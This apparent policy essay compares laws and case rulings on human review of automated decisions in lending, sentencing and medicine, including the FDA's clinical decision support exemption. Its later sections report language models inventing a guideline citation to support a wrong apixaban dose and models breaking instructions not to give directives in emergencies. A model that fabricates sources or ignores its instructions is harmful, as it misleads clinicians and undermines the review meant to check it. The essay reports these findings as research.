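None of this is enforceable yet. The rules become final 20 days after publication. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion and might not file it. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring cases under the act's disclosure and review provisions, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, which divides fault between the supplier and the deployer.

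### Human involvement in California and the UK

California's rules, which also apply from 1 January 2027, have a higher threshold. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

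These conditions resemble Colorado's, but in California the rules don't apply at all to a bank whose officers meet them. In Colorado, the presumption arises first, and the bank might then rebut it with similar evidence. Where California's rules do apply, they can demand more, since a business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

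The loan example is a little artificial here, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers. If the rules did apply, the refusal rates would be little help in judging whether an officer was involved. Anna may understand the score, read every file and agree with the score 98 times, and she would still be involved. Ben may approve 30 applicants because he recognises their names, without knowing what the score measures. He would fail the test, even though he disagrees with the score far more often than Anna does. An officer whose software blocks every approval below 580 would also fail, even if they read every file carefully.

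The UK has a similar test with less detail. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The act permits most such decisions if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may consider SCHUFA, but it does not bind them, because the EU court decided it after the UK had left the EU.

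The act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, addressed the idea in guidance on AI written for the previous version of the law. It expected reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Anna's case comes close to this. Her 98 refusals would not prove that she failed to assess the recommendations, but a regulator would want to check her notes for evidence that she did.

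### A decision that nobody thought about

These tests all check whether too little human thought went into a decision. An Australian court went further and concluded that, without human thought, there had been no decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed a large sum in tax and interest. A tax officer entered information into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template with a payout figure described as including the interest. The taxpayer borrowed money and paid that amount. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake, that nobody had decided to waive the interest, and that he still owed it.

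Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was the outward act, but no officer had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to how agencies make decisions, which may involve little or no human thought, and he was concerned about people who rely on what an agency tells them.

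The majority's view in *Pintarich* prevents a software error from binding the government, but it also lets an agency send a letter that looks exactly like a decision and later disown it. This narrow meaning of "decision" left the taxpayer unable to hold the tax office to its letter. In *SCHUFA*, the EU court widened the meaning so that a person harmed by a score would have someone to question. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

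*Pintarich* concerns public authorities, so it would matter to our applicants only if the lender were a government agency. Anna's refusals would probably count as decisions, because reading "540" and choosing to refuse is a mental process, even if a very short one. But if the agency's software sent the letters before any officer had opened the files, the 98 refusals might not be decisions on the majority's reasoning.

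### What the bank would have to show

The table assumes that both officers can approve applicants below the cutoff, and that a public agency is the lender in the Australian row.

| Test | In force on 6 December 2026? | Anna refuses 98 of 100 | Ben refuses 70 of 100 | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, SCHUFA: does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Yes | Probably, so the score itself is an automated decision | Unclear | Refusal rates above and below the cutoff |
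| Colorado: did the output materially influence the decision? | No; from 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Presumed | Presumed, but easier to rebut | Time spent, other material reviewed, authority, contrary decisions |
| California: was a human involved? | No; from 1 January 2027 | Depends on how Anna works | Depends on how Ben works | Training, file notes, power to change the result |
| UK: was there meaningful human involvement? | Yes | Doubtful without proof of real assessment | Likely, if Ben had reasons | Notes on individual cases, extent of profiling |
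| Australia, *Pintarich*: did someone reach a conclusion? | Yes | Yes, if Anna considered each case before the letter went out | Yes, on the same condition | Who did what before the letter went out |

Jurisdictions disagree most about a careful officer who usually agrees with the score. If Anna reads every file, understands the model and could overrule it, her refusals are human decisions in California and very likely in the UK. Colorado would still presume that the score influenced her. In the EU, the bureau's score could be an automated decision despite her care, because the test in SCHUFA is how often refusal follows a low score, not how carefully the officer reads the file.

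That last result seems unfair to the bureau if the file supports the same decision as the score. People with low scores often have missed payments and heavy debts in their records, and an officer who never saw a score might refuse most of them too. The bank could test this by giving the same 100 applications to other officers with the scores hidden. The score would explain little of Anna's record if they refused about 95, but probably a good deal if they refused about 60.

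None of these laws requires such a comparison. Ordinary file notes are a poor substitute, because an officer who has already seen the score of 540 can easily find reasons to refuse. A bank that expects to have to prove independent judgment could ask its officers to record a provisional answer before they see the score.

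## Why is a human treated as the final authority?

Every test described above depends partly on how much a person contributed to the decision. Lawmakers, professional bodies and suppliers have at least six reasons for wanting a person to make the final decision. The person holds the legal power to decide, can answer for the result, may know something the model doesn't, can catch its errors, and can listen to the decision subject. The sixth reason is that the supplier benefits from having somebody else in charge. One of these reasons can apply when the others don't. For example, our loan officer may have the power to approve an applicant but know nothing about them beyond the score.

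### The pilot in command

Aviation has an unusually explicit rule about final authority. Under the US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command of an aircraft is "directly responsible" for its operation and is "the final authority" on it. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires, but the regulator can then demand a written report.

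Other rules make sure that the pilot can use this authority. According to *Who's the boss*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, the law defines the pilot in command as someone who is designated for the role before or during the flight and holds the appropriate qualifications. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the pilot of an airline flight "full control and authority" over the other crew members. Even after the control tower clears an aircraft to land, the pilot must watch for anything that would make the landing unsafe, according to Morris in *IFR Pilot Privileges and Limitations*. The pilot can see the runway, has trained for this situation and can abandon the landing. Being on board also gives the pilot a reason to be careful that a loan officer doesn't have.

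A loan officer whose software blocks every approval below the cutoff has the pilot's responsibility without the pilot's controls.

### Power that comes with an office

A statute or licence gives judges the power to sentence, doctors the power to prescribe and officials the power to refuse benefits. Courts in common-law countries generally presume that an official with a discretionary power must exercise it personally, unless the statute allows otherwise. A judge who automatically adopted every risk score would therefore fail to exercise that power, even if the scores were good. Some legislatures state the rule directly. A 2025 Texas law forbids health insurers from using algorithms to make an adverse coverage decision "wholly or partly", according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

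This reason explains who has the final say today, but not why a legislature should leave it with a human. Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) notes that a company called Doctronic has permission under a Utah state pilot project for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. The state's AI office continued the pilot even though Utah's medical licensing board had called for its suspension, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). A bill in the US Congress would explore letting approved AI prescribe drugs nationally. Legislators can reassign the power to decide, so anyone who wants doctors to keep it needs a further argument.

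### Someone who can answer for it

The best-known version of the accountability argument for human authority is a slide reportedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course. It says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

The slide's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. The page had been among the work papers of the poster's father, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, now attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but the date and source seem to rest on the poster's word.

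The slide's conclusion follows from its premise only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one accountable for it. Canada's directive does not assume this, since it lets software issue lower-impact decisions under a senior official's responsibility. A company can likewise pay a fine for what its software did.

Answering for a decision also involves giving reasons and bearing consequences. Language models can now produce fluent reasons, although these may not describe how the model reached its output. A model has no licence, salary or liberty to lose. This is a good reason to have a person or organisation that can be punished, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each case. Naming more people as accountable does not necessarily help. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warned that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

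### Missing facts and mistakes

A person may have information that the model lacks. Perhaps the loan applicant missed payments during a long hospital stay and has since returned to work, but the bureau's records show only the missed payments. The officer can take this into account if the applicant mentions it and the bank gives the officer time to listen, but an officer who sees only the score of 540 has less information than the model.

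A separate reason is that a person can catch mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth on the credit record, even without private information. A second check helps most when the person and the model tend to make different mistakes. How often people catch the model's mistakes is an empirical question.

In medicine, software was originally meant to check doctors' decisions. Richard and colleagues describe a US report from 2000 that estimated preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year. Governments then promoted software to remind and alert doctors. If software exists to catch doctors' errors, always giving doctors the last word lets some of those errors through.

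### Being heard

A person can also listen to the decision subject. A loan applicant might explain a default that looks worse on paper than it was. Software can accept a statement too, but a person can recognise a relevant reason that the form's designers did not anticipate. Many people also think that someone about to lose their liberty or their home is owed a hearing from another human being, whatever the effect on accuracy.

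A hearing is worth little if the person listening cannot change the result. An applicant may also prefer being correctly approved by a machine to being refused by a sympathetic officer. The right to respond was a main issue in the best-known American case on a judge's use of a risk score.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

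The sentencing report included an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years' confinement and five years' supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

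Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he made three objections based on his right to due process:

- He could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treated the way it weighed the factors as a trade secret.
- The score described groups of offenders, while he had a right to an individual sentence.
- COMPAS took his gender into account.

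All the justices upheld the sentence. On secrecy, they noted that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his history. He could dispute those answers or argue that other facts made the scores wrong. In an earlier case, the US Supreme Court had overturned a death sentence that relied partly on information the defendant had no chance "to deny or explain". The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis did have that chance.

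The justices took the second objection more seriously. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even with no violent offence on record. It expects its staff to disagree with the assessment in about 10% of cases. If the score determined the sentence, this might therefore violate due process, but the justices saw no problem with a judge considering the score alongside other evidence. They accepted that including gender made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on gender in choosing the sentence.

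The ruling limits what Wisconsin judges may do with COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must list these limits, with written warnings that

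- the company keeps its method secret,
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals,
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk,
- nobody had yet completed a study to validate it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring,
- its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The justices concluded that the judge had still decided Loomis's sentence, because the crime and his record supported it independently of the COMPAS score. The judge had said at a hearing after sentencing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

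### Can a judge weigh a score without understanding it?

Critics of the ruling object that a judge who cannot inspect a score cannot know how much weight to give it. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know which population COMPAS was comparing Loomis with. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the majority had refused it over her dissent.

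One reply is that judges often use evidence whose workings they don't understand, such as laboratory tests. They can still weigh a test if they know how often it is right about people like the defendant. This is reasonable in general, but it did not help in Loomis's case. New York had found the tool's predictions satisfactory for its own offenders, but Wisconsin had no such study, so its judges knew neither how the score worked nor how well it worked locally.

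The score also overlapped with the other evidence. According to Northpointe's guide, it depended largely on criminal history. The judge had already counted that history against Loomis, then said that COMPAS "reinforced" the assessment. The score added very little where it repeated that history, and without knowing the weights, the judge could not tell how much of the score was new information.

The justices replied that the other factors were enough. This supports Loomis's sentence, but it depends on the judge's recollection, because nobody sentenced him without seeing the score. And if the judge gave COMPAS "little or no weight", as the justices put it, we can learn little from the case about how a judge should use a score that affects the sentence.

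Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. A transcript might look the same whether a judge considered the tool or relied on it. Abrahamson's proposal would leave better evidence, because judges would have to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record.

### Why suppliers like a human in charge

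equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by the company behind COMPAS, presents the ruling as permission to use the tool "to aid judges", and points out that the score was not determinative. A supplier has good reason to describe its product this way. If a professional makes the decision, a person harmed by it has to show that the software was at fault and not just the professional's judgment. US medical software law adds another incentive, since some products escape regulation as medical devices if a doctor can independently review the basis for their recommendations.

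Giving a human the last word can be right even when it benefits the supplier, but convenience does not justify it. A useful check is whether the supplier gives that person what they need to disagree with the model. Northpointe made disagreement harder for judges by keeping its weights secret, although its rejected brief might have helped them.

### What medical bodies tell doctors

The US Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the state bodies that license and discipline doctors. Its guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. The boards have power over doctors but not over their tools, so it is natural for them to hold doctors responsible.

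The guidance expects doctors to have a reason for whatever they do with a recommendation. A doctor who follows one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. Doctors who depart from a recommendation should document why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care. This may encourage doctors to agree with the software, because when two treatments both meet that standard, a doctor who prefers the one it did not recommend has no obvious reason of this kind to document.

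FSMB does not want to ban models too complex for anyone to understand, but it asks doctors to give "a reasonable interpretation" of how such a model reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. Doctors can realistically explain their decision, because they can compare the recommendation with the patient's condition, but their interpretation of the model may be little more than a guess. They must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves, since informed consent is supposed to be a conversation with the patient rather than an AI-generated list of risks.

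The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, comes closer to the pilot rule. Under its standing policy, which Tyroch reproduces, a "qualified human" should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene or override the output when AI informs medical decisions, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. In June 2026 the AMA added that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, and opposed using it to replace physicians' review of insurance coverage.

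The association's more recent statements are less absolute. On 13 October 2026 it released a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence" and can change as the evidence does. An AI system with a strong enough record could therefore gain authority that a doctor now holds. Under the framework, accountability should depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. FSMB (2026) has set up a group to advise state boards on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor.

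NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice. The AMA also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Doctors would keep their authority over the tools while bearing less of the legal risk. This is unsurprising because the AMA represents doctors, but it is hard to object to protecting someone who could not have known that a product was faulty.

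### If models became more accurate than people

Some writers already expect doctors' involvement to make care worse. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, which argued that AI alone would probably outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI at the "cognitive" parts of medicine. Two of its authors have an interest in that conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs a health AI company and Vinod Khosla founded a venture capital firm, but their interest does not determine whether the argument is sound.

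If models became more accurate, error correction would weaken the most as a reason for giving a human the final say. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a doctor fixes half of those mistakes. The doctor improves the overall results only if they wrongly overrule fewer than 50 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about one in 18. If the model is wrong in only 10 cases and the doctor again fixes half, they must wrongly overrule fewer than five of the 990 correct recommendations, or about one in 200. A doctor who improves the first model's results could easily make the second's worse.

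The argument from knowledge would weaken more slowly. A model that is better on average can still lack a fact that matters for one patient, and a doctor who learns it should be able to act on it. But there will be fewer such facts as models gain access to more records and can question patients directly. Insisting on a doctor also disadvantages people who cannot see one. An emergency physician who joined an AI company argues in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care at all.

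Greater accuracy would not by itself change who has the legal power to decide, though it would give legislators a reason to reconsider. Software would still have no professional licence that could be revoked. Someone would have to answer for mistakes, but that could be the organisation running the system instead of a doctor approving each result. Suppliers would still find it convenient to name a human as the final authority, and if that human rarely had a good reason to disagree with the model, the arrangement would look more like a way to protect suppliers from blame.

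Even if a model were more accurate than a person, the claim to a human hearing would still hold, at least for people who value it for its own sake. Sentencing poses a further difficulty, because a model can be more accurate only on questions that have a correct answer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that sentences also serve to punish and deter, while COMPAS was built to predict reoffending and identify treatment needs. Even with a perfect forecast of whether Loomis would offend again, the judge would still have had to decide how much punishment he deserved for fleeing the police.

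## Why does US medical software law depend on the clinician's own review?

In US medicine, whether a regulator checks software before it is sold can depend on whether users can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can legally include software, and many need its clearance or approval before they are sold. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the definition of a device. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers certain software for health care professionals who can review the basis of its recommendations themselves.

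### The four criteria

To be exempt, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
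- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the intention is not for them to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets the first two criteria as concerning the software's input data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, whereas a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device. Similarly, exempt software may analyse a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself.

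### Advice for a professional

Under the third criterion, the software must advise a health care professional, a term that includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. It may inform the professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets this criterion, while a specific diagnosis or an instruction to give a particular drug generally does not.

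If the same list of treatments is meant for the patient, the software is a device. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* gives a common reason for the distinction: a professional may recognise a questionable answer and compare it with other clinical information, whereas a patient may rely on it more heavily. The exemption never covers patient software, although the FDA leaves some of it unregulated under other policies.

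The law therefore defines this user by professional status, not by authority to decide. Software that advises technologists can be exempt, even though a technologist may have no power to choose a treatment. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients about an operation, although patients can refuse to have it.

The FDA used to interpret the third criterion more strictly. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The law firm Covington pointed out that suppliers seemed to need a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

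The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The new guidance's examples include several risk scores. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

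Lawyers disagree about what this change did. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", meaning exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say that such software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The guidance supports their reading, because it refers to "enforcement discretion", which the FDA could withdraw without a change in the statute.

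The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so a supplier must decide in advance that no other option is reasonable. This is close to the judgment the exemption was supposed to leave to the doctor.

### Risk in general and risk within 24 hours

One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate this program as a device, but it does intend to regulate one with the same functions that predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours.

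The two programs could use the same inputs and similar calculations, but they leave the doctor with different amounts of time to review the result. If the program shows a high long-term risk, the doctor can repeat the blood pressure reading, look up the study behind the score and discuss treatment at the next appointment. A doctor who sees a high risk for tonight may have to decide immediately whether to admit the patient.

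The guidance contains several similar pairs:

| Software for a professional | Version the FDA does not intend to regulate | Version it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk | Future events in general | Events in the next 24 hours |
| Lung transplant risk | Death or complications within 90 days or a year, for planning before the operation | Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements |
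| Back pain | Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology report | Summary and diagnosis based on the radiologist's findings | The same, but the software also analyses the image |

Gonzalez and Newberger note that it is unclear how far ahead software must predict to avoid regulation. A supplier whose software predicts heart attacks over the next two weeks cannot tell from the table's examples whether the software is regulated.

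### What the doctor needs to see

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients,
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good that information must be,
- a plain-language account of how the supplier developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies,
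- relevant facts about the individual patient with each recommendation, including missing or unexpected data.

Suppliers may use another approach if it also lets the professional review the basis independently.

One example that passes is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor could work through the same guidelines and notice, for example, that the program had used an old test result.

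The FDA also describes a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its supplier trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the labelling identifies the intended users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. The program is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the algorithm's test results would apply to other patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

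Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2026 guidance allows less detailed explanations than the FDA expected before. Suppliers can summarise their general approach at a level that suits the user, and should put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading them. Busy doctors are more likely to read a short explanation, but suppliers can also put information where most doctors will never see it.

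### Intended review and actual review

The fourth criterion, in the statute as reproduced by govinfo, concerns what the software is intended to do, and the FDA looks for evidence of this in its design and labelling. Whether doctors actually review anything does not affect the exemption. If two hospitals buy the same exempt program, it is exempt in both, even if doctors at one read the supporting studies before choosing a treatment while doctors at the other have four minutes per patient and always accept the first item on the list. Under Colorado's new rules, by contrast, the time a decision maker had is evidence of whether the output influenced a decision.

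This approach makes practical sense because suppliers need to know before a sale whether their product is a device, and they cannot control how every doctor will use it. A credit bureau in the EU lacks that certainty after SCHUFA, because the legal status of its score depends on what lenders do with it. But an exemption that depends on the supplier's intentions is not evidence that any doctor reviewed the recommendation. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether doctors can find and understand the explanation, but not whether they will read it during a busy shift.

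The statute also lets the government end the exemption for particular software if its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. One factor it must consider is whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of a recommendation, which again doesn't depend on whether they actually review it.

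A score can be hard to review even when its supplier has published a description of it, as with NarxCare, a risk score for opioid-related harm. More than 20 US states have built NarxCare into their prescription monitoring programmes, and it has not gone through the FDA's premarket review. Its supplier, Bamboo Health, disclosed in 2023 that the score came from logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, and listed inputs such as the number of doctors and pharmacies a patient had used.

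In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the model from this description, using California prescription records and a national database of insurance claims. Bamboo Health had reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75% of flagged patients had the predicted outcome, but the reconstructed models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32.

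Bamboo Health's figure may still be correct. The company trained its model on overdose deaths, while the researchers had to predict treatment for opioid addiction or diagnosed opioid-related harm, and precision also depends on how common the outcome is. But if researchers with millions of records could not confirm the score's accuracy from its public description, a doctor seeing one patient is unlikely to be able to. The doctor could, however, check whether the patient had visited six pharmacies.

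Wang and colleagues also state that the FDA considers such risk scores to be devices. The FDA explicitly took that position in 2022 but deleted the statement in January 2026.

### Can an opaque model qualify?

The FDA does not rule out machine-learning models, even though they are often too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. It includes machine learning among the methods a supplier might summarise, and it expects adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software". A doctor therefore does not have to understand every calculation.

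An opaque model could probably meet the fourth criterion if its supplier disclosed the inputs, the validation results and the main variables behind each recommendation. The main variables are the hardest to disclose, because methods for identifying them may only approximate what a complex model did. Even then, the doctor would mostly be reviewing evidence that the model is reliable, rather than the basis for its recommendation for a particular patient.

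Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that language models fail the requirement of independent review in three ways. Their actual reasoning is hidden, and any explanation they give afterwards is just another output. Their citations may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim. They also tend to present one confident answer without showing how uncertain it is.

The first objection is too strong if it means that doctors must be able to inspect a model's internal reasoning, because the FDA does not require that for other software. The problem with citations is more serious. Xu describes an invented case of an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.7 mg/dL. A language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites a guideline that does not exist. The drug's real prescribing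 information calls for half that dose, because the patient meets all three criteria for a reduction (age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL) and any two are enough.

A doctor who opened the prescribing information would find the mistake in a minute. Doctors can therefore review a language model's advice independently when a reliable source settles the question and they consult it. But they then have to do much of the work the model was supposed to save, and a convincing false citation makes that work seem unnecessary.

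A general chatbot is also hard to keep within the exemption. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support professionals without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then presented five emergencies, including cardiac arrest and sepsis, five times each. GPT-4 broke the instruction every time, and Llama 3 did so in 52% of its responses. Newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably. But the researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, so a model that followed the instruction might have been less useful to clinicians in these emergencies.

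A supplier can also submit a language model for review as a device. In December 2025, the FDA cleared one that performs a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it did not explain which functions are devices. The discussion paper changes no policy, so the January guidance still applies.

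Responses to the discussion paper raise doubts about how much clinicians can review. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for these devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This position does not contradict the exemption, since a doctor may be able to judge one recommendation but not evaluate a whole product. But under its interpretation of the fourth criterion, the FDA expects doctors to do some of both, because they receive validation results and have to judge whether these apply to their own patients.

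### Emergencies and a 2004 aviation paper

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The FDA also says automation bias increases in urgent situations, when users cannot adequately consider other information. In 2022, the FDA placed this restriction under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. The FDA has since moved it to the fourth, which made little practical difference, and still has not defined "time-critical".

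Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, published before smartphones were common. The criticism of the source is fair, because one old paper from another field is weak support for a rule that affects emergency medicine. The FDA could easily have cited more, since Xu points to research on automation bias in clinical settings and nuclear operations as well as aviation.

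However, the restriction does not depend on that paper. The exemption requires software to enable an independent review, and a doctor with 30 seconds cannot read a validation study, whether or not they tend to trust machines. Experience with urgent decisions helps doctors judge the patient, but not how well the software performed on similar patients. Classifying an alarm as a device lets the FDA examine evidence that the doctor has no time to examine, and does not ban the alarm from emergency departments.

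The better argument against the FDA is that regulation can delay a useful alarm or discourage a small company from building one, and the patients who miss out may be those who need treatment most urgently. A hurried doctor might also do better with a good alarm they cannot review than with no alarm. That depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how often doctors notice the errors, both of which a supplier can measure before selling it.

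## Do people with the final say correct the model's mistakes?

A person who reviews a model's recommendations can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. In experiments, doctors, judges and recruiters have often done both.

### When overriding helps

Suppose a decision has two options and only one is right. The model recommends the right one with probability p. The person wrongly overrides right advice at rate b and corrects wrong advice at rate c. The final decision is right if the person keeps right advice or changes wrong advice, so

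joint accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

Following the model every time would give an accuracy of p. The person therefore helps only if (1 − p)c exceeds pb.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and a reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes (c = 0.4). If the reviewer wrongly overrides 3% of the model's correct recommendations (b = 0.03), joint accuracy is 0.913, slightly better than the model alone. If b = 0.06, joint accuracy falls to 0.886, and the hospital or bank would do better without the reviewer. Because the model is right nine times as often as it is wrong, one extra percentage point of b cancels out nine extra points of c.

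The condition also requires more than half of the person's overrides to be right. The reviewer with b = 0.03 overrides 6.7% of all recommendations, and about 60% of those overrides are right. The reviewer with b = 0.06 overrides 9.4%, but only about 43% are right. A regulator who counted overrides might think the second reviewer was exercising more independent judgment, although that reviewer's decisions are worse.

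If someone overrides right and wrong advice at the same rate (b = c), they reduce the accuracy of any model that is right more than half the time. Overriding one recommendation in ten at random would reduce this model's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.82.

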